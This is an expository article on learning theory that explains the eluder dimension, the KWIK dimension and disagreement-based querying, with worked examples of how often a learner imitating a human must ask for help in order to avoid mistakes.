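# Eluder dimension, KWIK dimension and disagreement coefficients: how often a learner must ask

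## Learners that ask when they are unsure

A program that learns to imitate a person can avoid errors by handing over to that person whenever it is unsure. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what a learner can guarantee from the data it sees. Four of its quantities bound how often the program must hand over: the eluder dimension, the KWIK ("knows what it knows") dimension, the disagreement coefficient and the star number.

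In each round, the learner faces a situation, such as a patient's symptoms, an expense claim or a view of the road. It either answers by itself or makes a query, which means asking for the human's answer. It sees the human's answer only if it queries, so when it answers by itself, it never finds out whether its answer matched what the human would have done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses this protocol, with a query decision of 0 or 1 in every round. The paper calls the human a mentor; other authors write "expert" or "demonstrator".

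The learner starts with a class, which is a set of candidate rules, each a function from situations to answers. The target is the rule that produces the human's answers, and a problem is realizable if the target belongs to the class. The simplest guarantees all assume realizability, which is a strong assumption when the class is meant to describe a person.

As answers come in, they rule out parts of the class. The version space is the set of rules that agree with every answer seen so far. The region of disagreement of a set of rules V consists of the situations on which two rules in V give different answers:

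DIS(V) = { x : f(x) ≠ g(x) for some f and g in V }

A learner can therefore query exactly when the surviving rules disagree about the new situation, that is, when the situation lies in the region of disagreement of the version space. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published this method in 1994, and it is known by their initials, CAL. Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019), in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings*, describe it as conservative because it skips only answers that the learner can already work out from earlier ones. In a realizable problem where the human always answers according to the target, CAL never makes an error. The target agrees with every answer, so it always survives, and when all survivors agree, their common answer is the target's. A learner that must avoid every error cannot query less than CAL does, because when two surviving rules disagree, either may be the target,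 and any answer the learner gives by itself could be wrong.

### Thresholds on eight points

Suppose expense claims come in sizes 1 to 8, and an office manager flags every claim at or above a threshold the learner does not know. The learner's class contains nine rules, one for each threshold from 1 to 9. The rule with threshold a answers "yes" (flag it) for sizes a and above, so the rule with threshold 9 flags nothing. The manager's threshold is 6.

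| Round | Claim size | Thresholds still possible | Learner | Manager's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 to 9 | queries | no |
| 2 | 2 | 4 to 9 | answers "no" | not seen |
| 3 | 7 | 4 to 9 | queries | yes |
| 4 | 8 | 4 to 7 | answers "yes" | not seen |
| 5 | 5 | 4 to 7 | queries | no |
| 6 | 6 | 6 and 7 | queries | yes |

The region of disagreement covers all eight sizes at the start. The "no" on size 3 cuts it to sizes 4 to 8, since every remaining threshold is above 3. The "yes" on size 7 cuts it to sizes 4 to 6, and the "no" on size 5 leaves only size 6. After round 6 only one rule remains, so the region is empty and the learner no longer needs to ask the manager. It has made four queries and no mistakes.

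### Mistakes and queries

Settings differ in how they use the human's answer. In a deferral, the human's answer replaces the learner's own, so the learner cannot err in that round. In a label request, the learner's own answer still counts, and the learner uses the human's answer only to learn. For example, a trainee surgeon defers by letting the senior surgeon make the cut, and requests a label by making the cut and then asking whether it was right.

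Plaut and colleagues base the distinction on timing, since the learner sees the mentor's answer after acting in the standard theory but before acting in their models with irreparable errors. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the imitator defers to the demonstrator, who picks the action whenever the imitator queries. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), the learner predicts before deciding whether to request a label, and its prediction counts either way.

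The choice can change the number of mistakes without changing the number of queries. Suppose the learner in the run above guesses "yes" and requests the label whenever the surviving rules disagree. It still queries four times, but it makes two mistakes, on sizes 3 and 5, whereas the deferring learner made none.

Mistakes and queries need separate counts, and a learner can often trade one for the other. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, recount an earlier result for a finite class of N rules. A learner that may never err needs at most N − 1 abstentions, and one that may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)). With nine thresholds, allowing one mistake lowers the guarantee from 8 abstentions to 6. Zhang and Chaudhuri's learner sees the true answer in every round, whether it abstains or not. Seeing every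 answer would not help the CAL method in the realizable case, because all surviving rules already correctly predict any answer it does not ask for.

The number of queries matters because an imitator that defers to the human in every round makes no errors but saves the human no work. Cohen and colleagues point out that most of their safety theorems would be trivial without a bound on queries, since an imitator that always asked would satisfy them. Plaut and colleagues require the number of queries to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the share of rounds with a query falls towards zero and the learner becomes self-sufficient.

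In a toy simulation by Cohen and colleagues, a learner imitated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million candidate models of her choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried her about 487 times per run, or 1.5 percent of all steps, and no client quit. But in roughly five steps out of eight no client wanted anything, so the travel agent still made about 4 percent of the real decisions. The candidate models also included her true rule.

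In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that if the class of mentor policies is unrestricted, a learner can face cases in which it must either query constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. This holds even if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

### Where the situations come from

Every bound on the number of queries depends on how the situations arise. In the adversarial setting, an imaginary opponent picks each situation after seeing everything the learner has done, and a guarantee must hold whatever the opponent picks. In the random setting, each situation is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so the learner can expect future situations to resemble past ones.

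With the eight claim sizes, the number of queries depends on the order in which the sizes arrive. If the manager's threshold is still 6 and sizes 5 and 6 arrive first, the learner can identify the manager's rule with two queries. If the sizes arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6, each answer eliminates exactly one rule, so the learner must query all eight.

Random draws, with every size equally likely, fall in between, and the average is easy to work out. Size 2 triggers a query only if it turns up before sizes 3, 4 and 5, because a "no" on any of those would settle it. Each of the four is equally likely to come first, so the chance is 1/4. The same reasoning for the other sizes gives an expected total of

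(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 4.1

where the first bracket covers the sizes below the threshold and the second covers the rest. With 1,000 sizes and the threshold in the middle, the worst order costs 1,000 queries and random draws cost fewer than 14 on average.

An imitator cannot simply assume the random setting, even though no adversary chooses its inputs, because its own actions help decide what it sees next. A program that imitates a driver and drifts slightly towards the edge of the lane sees views of the road that the driver, who kept to the middle, never saw. It is more likely to make further mistakes in these unfamiliar situations.

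Cohen and colleagues summarize a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that quantifies the effect. Suppose an imitator performs a task of T steps and errs with probability ε per action in the situations that the demonstrator meets. If its errors did not affect later situations, it would make about Tε errors. When they do, the guarantee weakens to T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the figure rises from 0.01 to 1.

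Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) introduced KWIK learning in *Knows What It Knows*. They wanted guarantees that hold for any sequence of inputs because a learner's behavior can affect which inputs it sees. Assuming that an adversary chooses the inputs covers this case, since a bound that holds for every sequence also holds for the one the learner's behavior produces, however complex the dependence.

A learner that defers to the human when unsure and never errs is a partial exception, because it acts exactly as the human would and so meets the same situations. Those situations are still rarely independent draws, since each depends on the one before. The learner also cannot match the human perfectly if the human's answers vary.

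### Fixed and noisy answers

Human answers are fixed if the same situation always brings the same answer, and noisy if the answer is partly random. When answers are fixed, the learner can discard a rule after a single disagreement. When they are noisy, doing so would eventually discard the best rule, because even a manager who flags claims of size 6 nine times out of ten will sometimes let one pass. Bounds for noisy experts start from a tension that Huang and colleagues describe. The learner has to shrink its version space quickly, but it cannot bring back a good rule once it has discarded it. It therefore needs more queries to gather evidence before discarding any rule, and its guarantees usually hold only with high probability.

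### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

The theory often uses two older measures, one for each way that situations can arise. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of situations on which the rules in a class produce every possible combination of answers. It governs the number of mistakes when situations are random. For thresholds it is 1, since a single point can receive either answer but no threshold gives "yes" on 3 and "no" on 7.

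Suppose an adversary picks the situations, and a learner must answer each time before seeing the correct answer. The Littlestone dimension is the smallest number of mistakes that the learner can guarantee not to exceed. Daga and Ramu (2026) prove in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* that a class of c thresholds has Littlestone dimension log₂ c, rounded down. For thresholds on the points 1 to 8, the dimension is 3.

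For thresholds on the whole interval from 0 to 1, the VC dimension is still 1 but the Littlestone dimension is infinite, as Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. An adversary can always find another point between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes".

Neither measure gives the number of queries. On the eight claim sizes, a learner that must always answer can go with the majority of the surviving rules. Each mistake then removes at least half of them, so nine rules become at most four, then two, then one, and the learner makes at most three mistakes. A learner that may not err cannot rely on the majority. It must query even when the answer removes only one rule out of nine, so an adversary can force it to make eight queries. The gap widens quickly as the class grows. With 1,023 points instead of eight, the worst case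 is 10 mistakes for the learner that guesses and 1,023 queries for the learner that may not err.

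## The eluder dimension for rules with discrete answers

*Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) introduces the eluder dimension with a story about a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters. Everything she tells them must be new, in the sense that it doesn't already follow from her earlier answers. The eluder dimension is the number of answers she can give before the reporters have worked out her position. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, 2025) adapts the story to a program that faces a series of related tasks. Its measure is the number of tasks that can each give the program new information before it has worked out what the tasks have in common.

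The story also applies to a learner that defers to a human. The positions the politician might hold correspond to the rules in the class, her real position to the target, and the reporters' questions to the situations. She never lies, and the reporters know every position she might hold. The positions that fit all her earlier answers form the version space. Her answer to a question is still open if two of these positions would answer it differently, which means the question lies in the version space's region of disagreement.

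### Definition

Fix a class C and a target f in C. A list of situations x₁, …, xₙ, together with the target's answers, is an eluder sequence around f if for every i from 1 to n the class contains a rule hᵢ with

hᵢ(xⱼ) = f(xⱼ) for every j < i, and hᵢ(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)

The rule hᵢ is a witness that the answer at xᵢ is still open: it fits everything the learner has seen so far and would answer differently now. Each situation may have its own witness, and a witness may answer the later situations in any way at all. (The star number comes from the same definition with that freedom removed.)

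The eluder dimension around f, written e(f), is the length of the longest eluder sequence around f. The eluder dimension of the class, written e, is the largest value of e(f) over all targets f in C. If there is no longest sequence, the dimension is infinite.

This is essentially the version in Hanneke (2024), *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*. Russo and Van Roy worked with numerical rewards, and their definition lets both disagreeing rules change from one situation to the next. Later authors fixed one of the two as the target. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, calls the discrete version the policy eluder dimension, because a rule that maps situations to actions is usually called a policy in that field.

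When the human's answers are fixed and the problem is realizable, e(f) is exactly the worst-case number of queries that the CAL method makes on target f. CAL queries a situation only when earlier answers leave its answer open, so the situations it queries form, in order, an eluder sequence around f, which has length at most e(f). An opponent who presents a longest such sequence in order makes CAL query every time, so CAL can reach e(f) queries.

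In the earlier run with eight claim sizes, the learner queried sizes 3, 7, 5 and 6, which form an eluder sequence of length four around threshold 6. The order 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6 is an eluder sequence of length eight around the same target. No sequence can be longer, because a size is never open again once the manager has answered for it.

### Four classes of about a thousand rules

| Class | Situations | Rules | Eluder dimension | Littlestone dimension |
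|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on 1,000 points | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,000 | 9 |
| At most one exception among 1,000 points | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,000 | 1 |
| All labelings of 10 points | 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| Parities over 10 bits | 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |

For the thresholds, suppose the manager flags nothing and the claims arrive in order of size, starting from 1. When size i arrives, she has said "no" to every smaller size. The rule with threshold i fits those answers but would flag size i, so the learner can't yet deduce her answer. This happens for all 1,000 sizes. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses the same class and target to show that the eluder dimension can be far larger than the star number. A learner that guesses with the majority of the rules that fit the answers so far makes at most 9 mistakes on this class.

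The gap between queries and mistakes is even wider for the class with one exception. Suppose claims come from 1,000 suppliers and the manager flags the claims of at most one of them. If she flags none, the learner must still ask about the first claim from every supplier, because that supplier might be the exception, so it makes 1,000 queries and gets "no" each time. No order of claims reduces this number, whereas with thresholds a "no" on size 1,000 would settle all the other sizes. A learner that may make mistakes errs at most once, because it can answer "no" until it is wrong, and then it knows the exception.

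Russo and Van Roy use almost the same class to show that the eluder dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension, which is 1 here. On random draws, a learner that always predicts "no" is wrong only one time in n, so there is hardly anything to learn in the ordinary supervised setting. Their version leaves out the rule that flags nothing, and they give its eluder dimension as n. By their own definition it is n − 1, because once n − 1 suppliers are known to be "no", the remaining one must be flagged. Including the rule that flags nothing, as the table does, raises the value to n.

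In the class of all labelings, the manager has an opinion on each of ten unrelated matters, and the learner can't infer any answer from the others. The learner has to ask about each matter once, so the eluder dimension is 10. The Littlestone dimension is also 10, because an opponent can contradict all ten guesses and still be consistent with some rule.

A parity rule picks out some of the bits in a string and answers "yes" if an odd number of them are 1. For example, an unknown subset of ten wall switches might control a lamp, with each switch in the subset toggling it. There are 1,024 settings of the switches and 1,024 possible subsets. Some answers follow from others. With three switches, a learner that knows whether the lamp is on at settings 100 and 010 can work out the answer at 110, where the lamp is on if exactly one of those answers was "on".

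The answer for a setting is open only if the setting is not a sum of earlier ones, where the sum of two settings has up exactly those switches on which they differ. By linear algebra, at most ten settings in a row can meet this condition. The ten settings with a single switch up do, so the eluder dimension is exactly 10. With 20 switches there are about a million rules and a million settings, but the learner never needs more than 20 queries. The Littlestone dimension of the parities equals the eluder dimension because, as before, an opponent can contradict a guess about each single switch.

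All four classes have about a thousand rules, but their eluder dimensions differ by a factor of 100. The difference depends on how few rules an answer can remove. Each open answer about the lamp removes exactly half of the surviving subsets, whereas an answer about a threshold or a supplier may remove only one rule.

The Littlestone dimension never exceeds the eluder dimension e, because a learner can guess when the answer is open and otherwise give the answer the surviving rules agree on. This learner can err only on open answers, and there are at most e of those. The table shows that the Littlestone dimension can be 1 when the eluder dimension is 1,000.

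### Bounds from the size of the class

Let N be the number of rules in a finite class and K the number of possible answers. Hanneke proves that

log_K N ≤ e ≤ N − 1

Li and colleagues had already published the upper bound. The proof is that each situation in an eluder sequence has a witness that agrees with all of the target's earlier answers and that the target's answer now rules out. The target itself is never ruled out, so the sequence contains at most N − 1 situations. Li and colleagues also note that e cannot exceed the total number of situations, since none can be open twice.

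The lower bound comes from building a long eluder sequence with the pigeonhole principle: if N objects go into K boxes, some box holds at least N/K of them. The construction determines the target along the way rather than fixing it at the start.

1. Start with all N rules as survivors.
2. Choose any situation on which two survivors disagree. While at least two survive, one exists, because two different rules must differ somewhere.
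3. Sort the survivors by their answers to that situation. This gives at most K groups, and the largest contains at least a fraction 1/K of the survivors.
4. Record the largest group's answer as the human's answer, and keep only that group.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one rule is left. That rule is the target.

Every situation on the list was open when it was chosen, so the list is an eluder sequence around the final rule. After m rounds, at least N/Kᵐ rules remain. The construction can stop only when a single rule remains, so N/Kᵐ ≤ 1 and m ≥ log_K N.

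On the eight claim sizes there are nine rules and two answers. If the first situation is size 5, the rules with thresholds 1 to 5 give "yes" and those with thresholds 6 to 9 give "no", so the construction records "yes" and keeps five rules. Size 3 then leaves three rules, size 2 leaves two, and size 1 leaves one. This sequence has length four, which is the minimum whichever situations the construction picks, because log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2. Taking the sizes in the order 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1 gives a sequence of length eight, because each recorded "yes" removes only one rule.

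Both bounds are tight. The thresholds and the single exception reach N − 1, while the labelings and the parities reach log₂ N. For yes-or-no answers, log₂ N is the number of bits needed to single out one rule in the class, and each answer gives at most one bit. A class of a million such rules must therefore have an eluder dimension of at least 20, but it could be as high as 999,999.

### Infinite classes

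The same construction works on an infinite class if there are finitely many possible answers. When an infinite set of surviving rules splits into finitely many groups, at least one group is infinite. The construction can keep an infinite group in every round, so it can always find another disagreement. Hanneke concludes that every infinite class with finitely many answers has infinite eluder dimension, and even has a single infinite eluder sequence.

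Li and colleagues had shown that the eluder dimension of a yes-or-no class is finite exactly when both the star number and the length of the longest threshold pattern in the class are finite. Hanneke's theorem replaced this with a simpler test, which is whether the class has finitely many rules.

The condition on the number of answers cannot be dropped. Suppose a manager reimburses every meal with the same sum, which could be any whole number of dollars. The class has infinitely many rules, one for each sum, but a single answer reveals which one applies, so the eluder dimension is 1. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that each situation has finitely many possible answers, even if no single limit covered all situations.

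A class with infinite eluder dimension can still contain easy targets, because the worst target determines the dimension. Suppose there are infinitely many suppliers, and the manager either flags no claims or flags all claims except those from one trusted supplier. If she flags none, any two queries about different suppliers identify her rule. After the first "no", the only remaining rules are the one that flags no claims and the one that trusts that supplier, and a "no" on any other supplier eliminates the second. If she trusts one supplier, an opponent can keep presenting the others, and the learner must keep asking because each new supplier might be the trusted one. So e(f) is 2 when f flags no claims and infinite for every other rule in the class.

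An infinite dimension also doesn't always mean that the learner keeps asking forever. Suppose claim sizes are whole numbers with no upper limit, and the manager's threshold, which could be any positive whole number, is 6. She can say "no" to at most five sizes. Her first "yes", on some size M, leaves at most M possible thresholds, and each later query removes at least one more, so the learner eventually stops asking. But nobody can state a limit on the number of queries in advance, because the opponent can choose M as large as he likes. The infinite sequence given by Hanneke's theorem consists entirely of "no" answers, and no single threshold in the class produces all of them.

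If the threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, the opponent can always pick another size whose answer the learner can't yet work out, so the learner may have to ask forever.

Rounding makes such a class finite, but its eluder dimension can still be large. If claims are in whole cents up to 1,000 dollars, there are 100,000 claim sizes and the eluder dimension is 100,000. A neural network with finite-precision weights can also represent only finitely many rules, though the number is enormous.

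### Chains of version spaces

Hanneke also describes the eluder dimension without using sequences of situations. For a target f, each finite set of the target's answers produces a version space. The eluder dimension e(f) is the number of steps in the longest chain of these version spaces in which each one lies strictly inside the one before, so it is the greatest number of times that the list of remaining candidates can shrink.

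In the earlier run, the list of possible thresholds shrank four times, once for each query.

Every eluder sequence gives a chain of the same length, because each answer removes its witness and so shrinks the version space. Conversely, every chain gives an eluder sequence of the same length. Whenever the version space shrinks, some answer behind the smaller set must contradict a rule in the larger set, and the situation of that answer becomes the next in the sequence. The contradicted rule is a witness because it agrees with all the answers behind the earlier sets in the chain, including those already chosen. For any target in the class, the same identity holds for regions of disagreement. Hanneke writes that it is not yet clear what the identity implies for learning.

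A closely related result followed two years later. Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability*, study a quantity called height, which other authors had introduced for a problem in topology. Take any group of rules from a finite class. Write down an answer for each situation on which the whole group agrees, and leave a blank wherever two of its members differ. The result is a partly completed answer sheet. The height of the class is the largest number of such sheets that can stand in a row, where each sheet keeps all the answers of the previous one and adds at least one more. Blondal and colleagues prove that

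height = e + 1

In the run with the expense claims, four queries produce five sheets. The first is blank, the second has answers for sizes 1 to 3, the third adds sizes 7 and 8, the fourth lacks only size 6, and the fifth is complete.

The proof that the height is at least e + 1 starts from a longest eluder sequence, with the target and all its witnesses in one group. The witnesses are then removed one at a time, beginning with h₁. While hᵢ is in the group, situation xᵢ is blank, because hᵢ and the target differ there. All later witnesses agree with the target on xᵢ, so xᵢ gets an answer as soon as hᵢ is removed. Each removal thus adds an answer, and e removals give e + 1 sheets. The proof of the converse reverses the argument, picking one newly answered situation from each sheet.

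Because of the equation, results about height also apply to the eluder dimension. Blondal and colleagues cite one about random classes, in which N rules each give an answer for N situations and a fair coin decides every answer. With probability approaching 1 as N grows, the height of such a class is at most a constant times log N. Most classes with N rules and N situations are therefore near the lower of Hanneke's two bounds. Each answer in a random class is informative because about half of the rules give "yes" for any given situation. The large dimensions in the table come from more structured classes, namely cut-offs and rare exceptions, which both tend to be common in office rules.

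A class of rules can have a small eluder dimension even when weighted sums of a few numerical features cannot reproduce all its rules, which answers a question Li and colleagues asked. The parities over 20 bits have eluder dimension 20, but any such weighted sum needs at least 1,024 features, by a 2002 theorem of Forster that Blondal and colleagues cite.

The eluder dimension of a yes-or-no class limits how many features the class needs. Li and colleagues conjectured that the number of features could grow without bound while the eluder dimension stayed constant, and Blondal and colleagues refuted this. For the eluder dimension, the refutation also follows from Hanneke's lower bound, since a yes-or-no class with eluder dimension e has at most 2ᵉ rules and one feature per rule is always enough, so the class needs at most 2ᵉ features.

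The eluder dimension can also be large when the rules are linear. A threshold rule, which compares a single feature with a cut-off, is about as simple as a linear rule can be, yet the thresholds in the table reach the maximum of N − 1.

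## The KWIK dimension: "I don't know" answers when mistakes are forbidden

The eluder dimension gives the worst-case number of queries for one method, CAL. Li, Littman and Walsh instead defined what a learner must achieve, whatever method it uses, and then looked for classes in which some method achieves it.

In the motivating example for KWIK learning, a program repeatedly crosses a small road map and has to find the cheapest of three routes. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the weights are unknown. The program starts with the middle route, which costs 13. Setting every weight to 1 fits everything observed so far and gives the top route a cost of 14. A program that relies on this fit will take the middle route forever, even though the top route actually costs 12.

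A more careful program deduces the costs it can. On the middle route, a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) cost 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) cost 1, so a stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. The program can then conclude that the bottom route costs 14 without taking it. But no combination of known costs gives the cost of (0, 0, 1), which occurs on the top route. The program detects that it can't deduce this cost, so it tries the top route next.

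### What a KWIK learner must achieve

The learner and an imaginary opponent both know the class, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The opponent picks a target from the class and then presents situations one at a time. In each round the learner either answers or says "I don't know", which is a query and brings it the true answer or a noisy version of it. Li, Littman and Walsh impose two conditions:

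- Every answer the learner gives must be within ε of the true one. A single answer outside that range makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run may be at most δ.
- The number of "I don't know" answers may not exceed a limit B(ε, δ), even if the target lies outside the class and accurate answers are impossible.

Ideally, B is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the class, such as the number of features.

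Li, Littman and Walsh knew of no single number that serves as the VC or Littlestone dimension does in other settings. They catalogued examples and listed finding such a "dimension" as an open problem. Later authors have not agreed on a definition of "KWIK dimension". Here the term covers only the simplest case, with fixed answers, ε = 0 and δ = 0. The KWIK dimension of a class is the smallest number m for which some learner never makes a mistake and says "I don't know" at most m times, for every target and every order of situations.

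### Bounds for simple classes

The simplest learner memorizes answers. It outputs "I don't know" the first time a situation comes up and repeats the recorded answer afterwards, so it needs at most one query per situation. Li, Littman and Walsh also describe enumeration, which applies CAL to a finite class of N rules and so needs at most N − 1 queries.

"Knows What It Knows" compares memorization and enumeration on a bar with n regulars. One regular, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner sees which regulars are present and has to predict whether a fight will break out. There are 2ⁿ possible groups but only n(n − 1) ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. For ten regulars, memorization may need up to 1,024 queries and enumeration at most 89. For 20 regulars, the figures are about a million and 379.

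The bound of 89 queries can be lowered to 81. If a group of g regulars stays peaceful, the learner can rule out all g(10 − g) castings with the troublemaker inside the group and the peacemaker outside it. That is at least nine castings unless the bar is empty or everyone is there, and in those two cases the learner doesn't need to ask. A fight rules out at least 65 castings. The first answer therefore leaves at most 81 of the 90 castings, so the learner needs at most 80 more queries, or 81 in total.

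Enumeration does not work for an infinite class, but some infinite classes need very few queries. If the answer is a weighted sum of d known features, as on the road map, d queries are enough, by the same linear algebra that limits the parities. If the answer is the distance to an unknown point in the plane, three are enough. The first answer places the point on a circle, and the second leaves at most two candidates. A third query, from a place off the line through the first two, decides between them. As long as the opponent chooses places on that line, the learner can answer correctly without knowing which candidate is right, because both are equally far from every place on it.

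A learner may also not know what kind of rule it faces. Li, Littman and Walsh handle this by combining k learners, one for each kind. The combined learner answers "I don't know" when any of them does or when two of them disagree, and it drops every learner whose answer turns out to be wrong. The number of "I don't know" answers it gives is at most the sum of the k learners' separate limits, plus k − 1.

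Suppose a courier's fee in dollars is either the distance in kilometers from an unknown depot on a straight road or a flat charge plus a rate per kilometer along the road. Deliveries at kilometers 2 and 8 cost 2 and 4 dollars. The depot learner concludes that the depot is at kilometer 4, and the flat-charge learner finds a charge of 4/3 dollars and a rate of 1/3 dollar per kilometer. For a delivery at kilometer 1, they predict 3 dollars and 5/3 dollars. Because these differ, the combined learner answers "I don't know", is told that the fee is 3 dollars, and drops the flat-charge learner.

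Other classes look just as simple but need an enormous number of queries. Suppose an expense claim can show any of ten warning signs, such as a missing receipt or a weekend date. The manager flags a claim if it shows at least one sign she cares about. She might care about any subset of the ten, so the class has 1,024 rules.

Suppose she cares about all ten signs, and the claims arrive in order from most signs to fewest, starting with one that shows all ten. At each claim, the learner has to ask because she could still care about exactly the signs that this claim lacks, in which case she would flag every earlier claim but not this one. The learner therefore makes 1,023 queries, the most that any class of this size can require, and hears "yes" every time. A learner that guesses with the majority of the surviving rules makes at most ten mistakes.

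Li, Littman and Walsh report a similar gap for the mirror image of this class, in which every condition on a list of up to n must hold. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while the number of queries needed by a learner that must avoid mistakes can grow at least as fast as 2^(n/2). *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the demand for certainty "excessively strong" and uses the class of single exceptions as its example.

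### Equality with the eluder dimension

When answers are fixed and no error is permitted, the KWIK dimension of a class equals its eluder dimension e. This follows from the two definitions alone.

The KWIK dimension is at most e because CAL never errs and the situations it queries form an eluder sequence.

For the other direction, take any learner that never errs and any eluder sequence x₁, …, xₙ around a target f. The opponent presents the situations in that order. When xᵢ arrives, the learner has seen at most the target's answers to the earlier situations, and the witness hᵢ agrees with all of them. As far as the learner can tell, the human may be following either f or hᵢ, which give different answers at xᵢ. Any answer would be wrong for at least one of them, so the learner has to say "I don't know" in all n rounds. If e is finite, the opponent can choose a sequence of length e. If e is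 infinite, the opponent can choose one of any length, so the number of queries has no limit.

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced five years after the KWIK paper, therefore solves the open problem of Li, Littman and Walsh in its simplest case. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Reliable prediction* considers KWIK learning as a way to predict people's answers to yes-or-no questions. It warns that it is hard to show that a class is KWIK-learnable unless the class is a small finite set of predictors or consists of linear ones. The eluder dimension helps to explain this difficulty. When answers are exact and yes-or-no, every infinite class has infinite eluder dimension by Hanneke's theorem, so it has no KWIK limit. Classes of weighted sums or distances can be infinite and still have a KWIK limit because a single answer can take infinitely many values and so can rule out almost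 the whole class.

Allowing a small probability of failure hardly helps the learner. Suppose the learner may randomize and may fail on a run with probability at most δ. The opponent again presents an eluder sequence around f. By the end of round i, the learner has made an error, answered xᵢ as f would, or said "I don't know" at xᵢ.

An error has probability at most δ. An answer that matches f, with no earlier error, also has probability at most δ. The reason is that if the target were hᵢ, the learner would have seen the same answers and would behave in the same way up to this point, and its answer would then be an error. That leaves a probability of at least 1 − 2δ for "I don't know". Adding up the n rounds gives

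expected number of "I don't know" answers ≥ (1 − 2δ) · n

For thresholds on 1,000 points, even a learner allowed a 5 percent chance of failure has an expected query count of at least 900 in the worst case.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Allowing the learner a fixed number of mistakes in every run reduces its "I don't know" answers far more than allowing it a small chance of failure. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) study a learner that may make up to k mistakes and tries to minimize its "I don't know" answers. The learner sees the true answer in every round.

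Suppose the class has a million rules and the learner may make one mistake. In each situation, the learner counts how many surviving rules give each answer. If the smaller group has fewer than 1,000 rules (the square root of a million), the learner gives the larger group's answer. Otherwise it asks. Each query before the mistake removes at least 1,000 rules, so there are at most 1,000 such queries. A mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 rules, and enumeration then needs fewer than 1,000 more queries. The total is at most 2,000, compared with 999,999 for a learner allowed no mistakes. If the learner adjusts its cut-off as the number of surviving rules shrinks, the guarantee for N rules improves from 2√N to √(2N), or about 1,414 here.

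Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. A person with one egg must try the floors one by one from the bottom up, but a second egg lets them skip floors until the first egg breaks.

For k mistakes, the cut-off is N^(k/(k+1)). Let Q(N, k) be the number of queries that the method guarantees for N rules. At most N^(1/(k+1)) queries come before the first mistake, which leaves fewer than N^(k/(k+1)) rules and an allowance of k − 1:

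Q(N, k) ≤ N^(1/(k+1)) + Q(N^(k/(k+1)), k − 1)

Each of the k + 1 stages contributes the same amount, so the total is at most (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)). With a million rules, allowing two mistakes lowers the bound to 300 queries, and allowing five lowers it to 60. If 19 mistakes are allowed, the learner never needs to ask, because it can always answer with the majority of the remaining rules.

These savings depend on the learner finding out when it has erred. If a deterministic learner sees the human's answer only when it asks, permission to make k mistakes doesn't reduce the number of queries it needs in the worst case. The opponent can take a longest eluder sequence and present each of its situations 2k + 1 times in a row. If the learner gets through all the presentations of xᵢ without asking, everything it has seen fits both f and hᵢ, and each of its 2k + 1 answers is wrong under at least one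 of those two rules. It has therefore made at least k + 1 mistakes under one of them, which is more than it is allowed. So it has to ask about every situation in the sequence at least once, just like a learner that may never err.

Counting the surviving rules also takes too long when the class is very large. For the class of warning signs, Sayedi and colleagues give a fast method that tracks which signs are relevant, irrelevant or undecided. The learner flags any claim that shows a relevant sign and passes any claim that shows only irrelevant ones. When a claim shows no relevant sign but some undecided ones, the learner's response depends on how many are undecided. If there is exactly one, the learner asks, and the answer shows whether that sign is relevant. If there are two or more, the learner guesses that the manager will flag the claim, and a wrong guess shows that all those signs are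 irrelevant.

Each query settles one sign and each mistake settles at least two, so a learner that makes M mistakes on n signs makes at most n − 2M queries. With ten signs, it makes at most ten mistakes and queries in total, while the learner that is forbidden to make mistakes could need 1,023 queries.

The same mixture is useful for learning from a teacher. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison's *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* uses a framework that combines KWIK learning with a limit on mistakes, for a learner that both explores by itself and watches demonstrations.

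### The extended Littlestone dimension

For a given k, the bound (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)) depends only on N, the number of rules. Zhang and Chaudhuri found the exact worst-case total of mistakes and queries for deterministic learners, for every class with yes-or-no answers and every number k of allowed mistakes.

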